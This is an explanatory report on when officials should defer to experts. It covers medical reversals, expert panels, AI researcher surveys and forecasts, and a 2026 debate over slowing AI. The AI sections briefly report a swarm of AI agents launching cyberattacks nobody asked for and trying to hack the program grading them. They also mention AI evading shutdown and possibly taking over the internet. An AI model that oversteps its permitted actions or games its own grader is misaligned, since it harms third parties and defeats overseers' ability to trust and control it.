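Few professionals are skilled at everything they do. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may judge unpaid bills better than signs of fraud. Professionals' confidence does not show which tasks they do well, because a wrong intuition feels just like a right one. Curtis LeMay's certainty about the Soviets in 1962 is an example.

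Pandemics, financial crises and nuclear confrontations are too rare for anyone to learn about them through practice, so experts' hunches about them deserve little weight. But scientists have other ways to learn, such as the controlled trials that AIDS researchers used instead of relying on intuition. When experts cannot learn the answer to a question from experience, a government should ask whether they have tested their answer or are relying on judgment.

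### How often established medicine was wrong

Medicine is a good place to look for mistakes in expert consensus, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covers every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The practice did no better than a lesser treatment or none in 146 articles (40 percent) and did better in 138 (38 percent). The other 79 were inconclusive. Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013) gives the example of stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. Inserting them in patients with stable heart disease had become a business worth billions of dollars a year, though most of these patients did just as well on medication alone.

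Vinay Prasad, who led the study, told Medical Xpress that 40 percent of current practice "was found to offer no benefits." This overstates the result, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and rarely run trials of treatments that clearly work, such as setting a broken leg. The rate has also varied between studies. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or 24 percent. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 such trials, or 13 percent.

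Doctors had adopted many of the reversed practices without a randomized trial, because the practices seemed biologically plausible or because weaker studies supported them, so the consensus was not mature. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that companies alone funded 9 percent of the reversal trials, whereas industry paid for 35 to 49 percent of the trials in the main American registry between 2006 and 2014. The two groups of trials are not strictly comparable, but a company has little to gain from testing a treatment that doctors already prescribe.

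These counts give a minister little reason to override doctors. Even if a quarter of established practices are wrong, the odds that any one of them is right are three to one. To justify overturning it, a minister needs evidence that is more than three times as likely if the practice fails as if it works. Such evidence usually comes from trials, and medical researchers ran the trials that exposed these mistakes.

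### Should officials simply count the experts' votes?

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *The Parliament of the Experts* (2009) that on questions of fact, causation or prediction, an expert panel's vote will on average be more accurate than the judgment of the agency head it advises. He thinks agency heads should follow a clear majority, even when they read the evidence differently, unless there is a good reason to doubt the panel itself, such as signs that its members copied one another or had a stake in the result.

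Condorcet's reasoning supports him. In the earlier example, the majority of fifteen independent experts is right about 79 percent of the time. Suppose the agency head is right 70 percent of the time, more often than any one of them. If the head's errors are independent of the panel's, the panel will still be right in about 61 percent of the cases where they disagree. Tetlock's results also support him. Collins reports that the flexible experts' average forecast beat about 70 percent of those experts individually, and the single-theory experts' average forecast beat 95 percent of the single-theory experts.

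One objection is that real panel members are rarely independent, as Ford's show of hands in 1976 illustrates. Vermeule's rule allows for this, since shared training is a reason to doubt the panel. But any agency head can claim such a reason. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made the kind of argument the rule permits when he accused his vaccine advisers of sharing the industry's "paradigms." Agency heads who make that claim should have to support it, for instance by showing that experts with different funding reach a different answer.

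The rule also gives power to whoever chooses the panel, and both Mbeki and Kennedy chose panels that suited them. American law may offer little protection against this. *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (Wagner, 2026) attributes doubts about the reliability of agency science to the role administrative law gives political officials under any president. Fixed terms and outside nominations would make a panel's vote more trustworthy.

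A vote also doesn't record how likely each member thinks the event is. Ford's advisers could have raised their hands whether they put the chance of a pandemic at 2 percent or 20 percent, and an agency head needs that estimate to apply the cost-loss rule. Collecting written estimates from each member before the discussion would preserve the differences and make it harder for members to copy one another.

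The historian Wilfred McClay, as summarized in The Wilson Quarterly, thinks governments too often refer hard questions to panels to avoid "the heavy lifting of actual politics." Vermeule's limit to facts and predictions addresses part of this complaint, if officials enforce it. Ford's question about whether to proceed with vaccination would have fallen outside that limit because it was partly about values.

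Vermeule's rule is therefore a good starting point when officials did not handpick the panel, the question is factual, and the field has tested its methods. The less a panel meets these conditions, the more its majority view needs checking.

### Questions to ask before deciding

- Which parts of the question are factual, and which are about values? Ask the experts only for the factual parts.
- Have these experts, or their field, answered questions like this one before, and did they find out when they were wrong? If not, have they tested the answer in some other way?
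- Who paid for the research, who supplied the data, and has anyone without a stake in the result repeated it?
- Which relevant field is missing from the panel?
- What probability does each expert give in writing, and what finding would change it?
- What is the best evidence on the other side, and who could check it before the deadline?
- If the decision proves wrong, can anyone undo the harm? Is there a smaller step that would buy time?
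- Suppose that a year from now the plan has failed badly. What went wrong? Klein has teams spend two minutes writing down their answers, because people raise doubts more freely once they have been told to assume failure. The exercise is better for finding objections than for estimating their likelihood. When Tetlock had experts split one forecast into many detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to far more than 100 percent.
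- If the plan is to override the experts, which of their facts is wrong, and how do we know?

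## What AI experts agree on, and how good their forecasts have been

A government that wants to ask AI experts these questions must first decide who the experts are. People who build AI systems know how they work, but rules for AI also depend on how fast the systems will improve and how people will use them. No single profession covers all of that, and different groups give very different answers.

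### Who counts as an AI expert

Surveys usually go to machine-learning researchers, who know which technical problems remain unsolved. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that these researchers may have no particular skill at forecasting. Employees of frontier AI companies see new models first, but they have a financial stake in them. Safety specialists, who study how AI could cause serious harm, have thought longest about catastrophe, but many chose the field because they were already worried.

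Social scientists and diplomats know more about how institutions cope with change. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI in 2035. They disagreed about most things, but more than 80 percent thought AI governance would be fragmented. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, but usually no special training in AI.

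Using AI every day does not make someone a good judge of it. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. Afterward the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with the tools. METR (2026) cites this gap of about 40 percentage points as a reason to doubt what people say in surveys about AI's effect on their work. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but programmers are probably no better at judging their own speed.

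### Two surveys that seem to conflict

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The survey is too old to rely on for forecast dates, but it is still the best-known picture of the range of opinion at the time. Sixty-eight percent thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. But the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

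The following summer, researchers at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers to an open question about what worried respondents most. Malicious use was the most common answer (11 percent), followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). Only 3 percent named existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction.

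These two surveys can both be right, though people cite them against each other. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues' respondents had similar views. They rated 11 possible problems, and 86 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem.

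The 3 percent figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for worries about aligning or controlling AI (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent). Together with existential risk, these add up to about 10 percent, nearly the share that mentioned malicious use, although some answers fell into more than one category. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure gives an incomplete picture.

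Each team has criticized the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as oracles and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that the 2023 survey came from an organization focused on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that AI would eventually be better than people at everything. The question about overall impact did include that assumption. The separate questions about extinction asked only about "future AI advances" or advanced AI systems, and the answers were similar.

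In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, replies that the invitation offered payment and did not mention risk, so that people without strong views would take part. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result did not come from worried people being keener to reply. She also notes that about 4 percent of the people UCL invited ended up in its results, compared with 15 percent in her survey. UCL's reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

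In both surveys, the people who didn't respond may think differently from those who did. But the UCL survey is good evidence of what researchers think about, and the 2023 survey is good evidence that few of them dismissed the possibility of disaster.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. The median answer was 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

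Forecast dates varied even more. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the 50 percent date for every *occupation* at 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the gap of almost 70 years seems to come from the wording or the surrounding questions. In another study, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some other rare events.

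A broad definition of catastrophe can also make a forecast sound more alarming than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts and reported that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Catastrophes included any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so these estimates are not comparable to estimates of extinction risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, there would be about an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

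Reporting can introduce a similar error. In 2025 an expert panel predicted what share of its members would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The organizers first misreported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers complained.

### How the choice of experts changes the answer

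In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question's wording was close to that of the 2023 survey, but their median estimate was five times as high.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI research | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 or 10%, depending on wording |
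| Safety leaders at the summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The summit's organizers acknowledged that attendees had probably already decided that the risk is serious. One critic added that they came mostly from one intellectual circle and had received the same reading list, though the organizers doubted that this had much effect. By the report's earlier formula, 59 people with strongly correlated judgments count as only a few independent experts. Even so, their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

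The public often hears only the higher estimates of AI risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. Those estimates were above the median for the field.

Opinion on how fast AI should advance may have changed more than opinion on extinction. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 27 percent preferred the current speed and 39 percent wanted it faster. In the UCL survey a year later, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). By November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) had reported a survey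 in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

A real shift is plausible, since AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and 1,171 company employees had asked in July for tools to control its pace. But the questions differed. Someone can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" without wanting it to slow down, and an option to stop may attract people who would not have chosen "much slower."

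### What most of them agree on

Most researchers agree on several things that matter to governments. In 2023, 70 percent thought society should give more priority to research on making AI safe. Most of them did not work on safety, so they were not simply asking for money for themselves. In the UCL survey, two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. In the same survey, researchers and the British public named the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

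AI experts disagree about how capable AI will become. In the UCL survey, 51 percent of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Five percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of the others. Governments therefore have no mature expert consensus about AI catastrophe to defer to, and a minister who cites "the experts" on the question has chosen which experts to cite.

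### Why experts disagree

Some researchers reject the case for catastrophic risk without knowing it well. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being shut down and to gain resources. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The survey does not show whether they were unworried because they had not heard the arguments, or had ignored the arguments because they found the subject far-fetched. The response rate was also low, at about a tenth of those invited.

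Discussing AI risk at length does not necessarily produce agreement. For a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought together 22 people. Half were AI specialists worried about extinction, and the others were skeptics, mostly superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its estimate much. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

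The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would see AI acquire dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about 1 percentage point. The groups agreed much more about the very long run. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity in some way over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

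Experts' views also differ by where they work. The newsletter The Attack Surface describes interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities about AI that improves itself by doing AI research. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more skeptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The difference may arise because company researchers can see how much of their own work AI already does, because they gain if investors expect explosive growth, or both.

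### Scoring the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Three questions were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

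| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The evidence favors the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 64 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

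Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the recent trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Tetlock's earlier experts had also lost to a similar rule. Assuming little change works well for slow-moving subjects such as nuclear arsenals, which may be why superforecasters did well overall but poorly on AI.

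### Testing the newer expert panel

The institute now runs a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Panelists with high estimates argued that mathematics suits AI because computers can check proofs. Those with low estimates thought the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI could not make.

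In November 2026 mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. This doesn't make the experts' 60 percent forecast wrong, but the proof came 14 years before the 2040 deadline. If their 60 percent had been spread evenly over the period, they would have expected only about a 7 percent chance by then. The 2023 survey was further off. Its respondents expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem around the middle of the century, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel.

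LEAP also asked about METR's "time horizon," which measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can do. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of three hours succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

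The trend rule that beat the tournament's forecasters implies that these forecasts were too low. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May would grow to more than six hours by the end of December and eight in early 2027. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR has few tasks this long, so its estimates have wide margins of error, but they would have to be very wrong for the 2030 forecast to be right.

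Experts in the same survey also estimated when most panelists would agree that AGI existed, defined as AI that could outdo strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median among those who expected it before 2100 was 2050. The safety leaders at the February summit had given 2033 for AI able to fill more than 90 percent of all jobs, including physical ones. Like the extinction odds, the gap between these dates reflects who was answering.

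Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. A group of them made public predictions for 2025 in a survey that Epoch AI, a research organization, later helped to analyze. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey was designed around the idea that automated research will cause a surge in AI's abilities, so it probably attracted people who already expected fast progress. Predicting one year ahead is also much easier than predicting fifteen.

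### What company leaders predicted

The leaders of AI companies make many predictions, and people remember the boldest ones, so the examples below are a biased sample, like the famous cases in the previous section. They cannot show how often these leaders are right.

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, but it was not, in any ordinary sense. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who then worked part-time at Google, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists.

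In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later this was roughly true of some teams at Anthropic, but far from true of the software industry as a whole. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his prediction was early, and he generalized too much from his own firm.

Other predictions have held up. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. AI has arguably reached that level in one discipline, mathematics. Since about 2011, when most researchers expected human-level AI to take much longer,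 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. That deadline is still two years away.

Predicting rapid progress helps these companies raise money, so officials have a reason to discount what their leaders say. But the leaders also know about models that nobody outside the companies has seen, and forecasters with less to gain have mostly underestimated progress. Insiders have sometimes underestimated it too. Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that AI had kept advancing faster than she predicted, however often she revised her forecasts.

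### Why forecasting progress well is not enough

Someone who predicts AI's test scores accurately may still be wrong about whether it will cause a disaster. The chance of a disaster depends on how capable AI becomes, whether capable systems would act against people's wishes or help people do great harm, and whether anyone would stop them in time. Suppose two experts both give a 90 percent chance that very powerful AI will exist by 2040, but one thinks such AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 30 percent. Their overall estimates of catastrophe would be 0.9 percent and 27 percent, yet they could score equally well on every question about benchmarks.

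The tournament's results fit this reasoning. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence, because the questions covered only a few years and the best and worst groups had similar scores. Still, nobody can yet use the tournament to tell whose extinction estimates to trust.

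Five years without a catastrophe would also give a government almost no evidence about which group was right. If the safety leaders' 25 percent risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in any five-year period is 98 percent, compared with more than 99.9 percent for the superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk. The quiet years before 2008 were similarly poor evidence against Rajan's warning.

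Still, forecasts of AI's progress can be relevant to estimates of the risk. The superforecasters gave the lowest odds of extinction and were also the most surprised by how fast AI improved. Those who thought extinction unlikely because powerful AI was a long way off should now raise their estimates, but the test scores are much less informative for those who thought people would keep control of powerful AI whenever it came. An official given any estimate should ask the expert which of these beliefs it depends on.

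## AI companies as experts: the 2026 dispute over slowing down

Officials who find outside researchers divided about AI can ask the people who build it. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees warned that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could control. President Donald Trump refused to slow it down because he thought China would gain, and his administration distrusted the companies' motives. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, who had insisted that their product was safe, the AI companies were warning of danger, but in both cases officials had to rely on people with money at stake.

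### Why the companies know the most

Training one of the most capable AI models takes a vast number of specialized chips, and few universities can afford them. In early 2024 a think-tank economist was already talking about "billion-dollar training runs" in an interview for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of the industry's influence on US rules. Academics who want to study the largest models often need a company's computers or cooperation, and another interviewee thought this pushed them toward research the company would find useful.

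The companies also see their models before anyone else does, and they choose what to publish about them. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had released much less information about GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, than about earlier models.

High pay draws experts to the companies. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) describes academics who take large salaries from technology companies while publishing under their university's name. Company staff often own shares as well, which can be worth a great deal. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell stock to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking private money at about $1.4 trillion. Government agencies cannot match this compensation. One of Wei's interviewees compared AI to the young nuclear industry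 of the 1950s and expected many people to move between government and companies, because most credible experts on AI policy had ties to industry or wanted to work for it later.

### How companies influence the rules

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, because officials can learn from companies without serving them. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy specialists in the United States and Europe, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and away from others. Lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy.

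A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because it puts officials in the position of civilians disputing strategy with the military, which produces the statistics and understands them better.

Most interviewees feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought companies had no such aim because AI was not yet a commercial success, but it has since become one. Another thought the cost of training already kept newcomers out, which is still a good point.

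Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, from lobbying to retaliating against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. The researchers acknowledge that the total does not measure how widespread capture is. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labeled each article separately and at first agreed completely on only 21 of the 100.

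Officials may also defer too much to technical experts without any pressure from companies. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) gives the example of a task force that Congress created to plan shared computing for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They wrote a 104-page report but spent only two paragraphs on the underlying question of whether the cost of computing kept people out of AI. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, thought that in most cases it did not. That is hard to believe of the largest models, but he was right that the question needed an economist.

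### The companies' warnings

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

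In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives." His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on making AI do what people intend, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

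Amodei called for slower progress that month in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

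He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. This would need government help, probably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

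Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favorably.

### The administration's response

On September 13, at a golf tournament in Ireland, Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI development. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces," according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He soon added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He also described opposition to AI and data centers as a "sick conspiracy" that would mainly benefit China, according to Dunya News' *Trump rejects calls to slow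 AI development* (2026).

Vice President JD Vance was milder. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but he found it odd that so many companies were begging for regulation, which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

The administration then took limited steps. After a summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced on September 25 that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and open a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

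On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding." His AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start."

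Congress did little. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described it as divided and thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI should remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

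### New proposals in November

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Its signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized the company for its decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if necessary. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

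Amodei responded to the wider debate at the end of the month with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside the companies. The law would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserted, rather than argued, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

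On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. A model that always gives the correct next word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10.

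Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on that measure and offered to cooperate, but doubted it would work. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could also get around it by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can make it better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

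### What the public thinks

In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026), Justin Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster | When | What respondents said | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | AI use is moving too quickly | 59% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September | Companies should slow or stop development | 55% | 41% |
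| Quinnipiac | September | Companies should slow or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published |
| AP-NORC | September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac results came from the same month, and question wording probably explains much of the 22-point gap between them. Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason to slow down and an end point, while CBS asked only about speed. The Fox poll shows that most voters were uneasy before the summer's incidents.

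Polls can help officials judge how much risk people will accept for faster progress, which is a question of values, but not whether AI is dangerous. Trump disagrees with most Americans about how much risk to accept, and in three of the four polls that reported results by party, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics think the companies' warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth a lot of money. Many people read Hubinger's post this way because it came weeks before Anthropic's planned stock sale. Vance instead explains the warnings as an attempt to get rules that the companies' smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

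The usual test of a warning's sincerity is whether the person giving it loses something by doing so. Suppose that 10 percent of researchers who expected a catastrophe would resign and publicly warn of it, but only 0.5 percent of those who did not expect one would do the same. Such a resignation would then favor sincerity by 20 to 1. If warnings attract investors, perhaps 60 percent of worried chief executives would give them and 40 percent of unworried ones, so an executive's warning would favor sincerity by only 1.5 to 1. These figures are invented, and a sincere warning can still be wrong.

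By this test, departing staff are the most believable. Coxon gave up his job and perhaps a great deal of money, depending on which shares he had already earned. But he also gained an enormous audience. And one resignation from a large company is little evidence of how many colleagues agree. Hubinger kept his job, but his admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence reflected badly on a company that markets itself on safety.

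The 1,171 signatures are weaker evidence than they might seem. The signatories share employers, data and incentives, and colleagues who disagreed had no statement of their own to sign. Signing took little courage at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed too. Granting the request would also have required little of the companies, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown.

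Executives' warnings are the hardest to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow. If everyone slowed together, Anthropic could keep its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." In another post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock sale. Karpf also finds Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to banking supervisors weak, because banks obey supervisors who can impose serious penalties.

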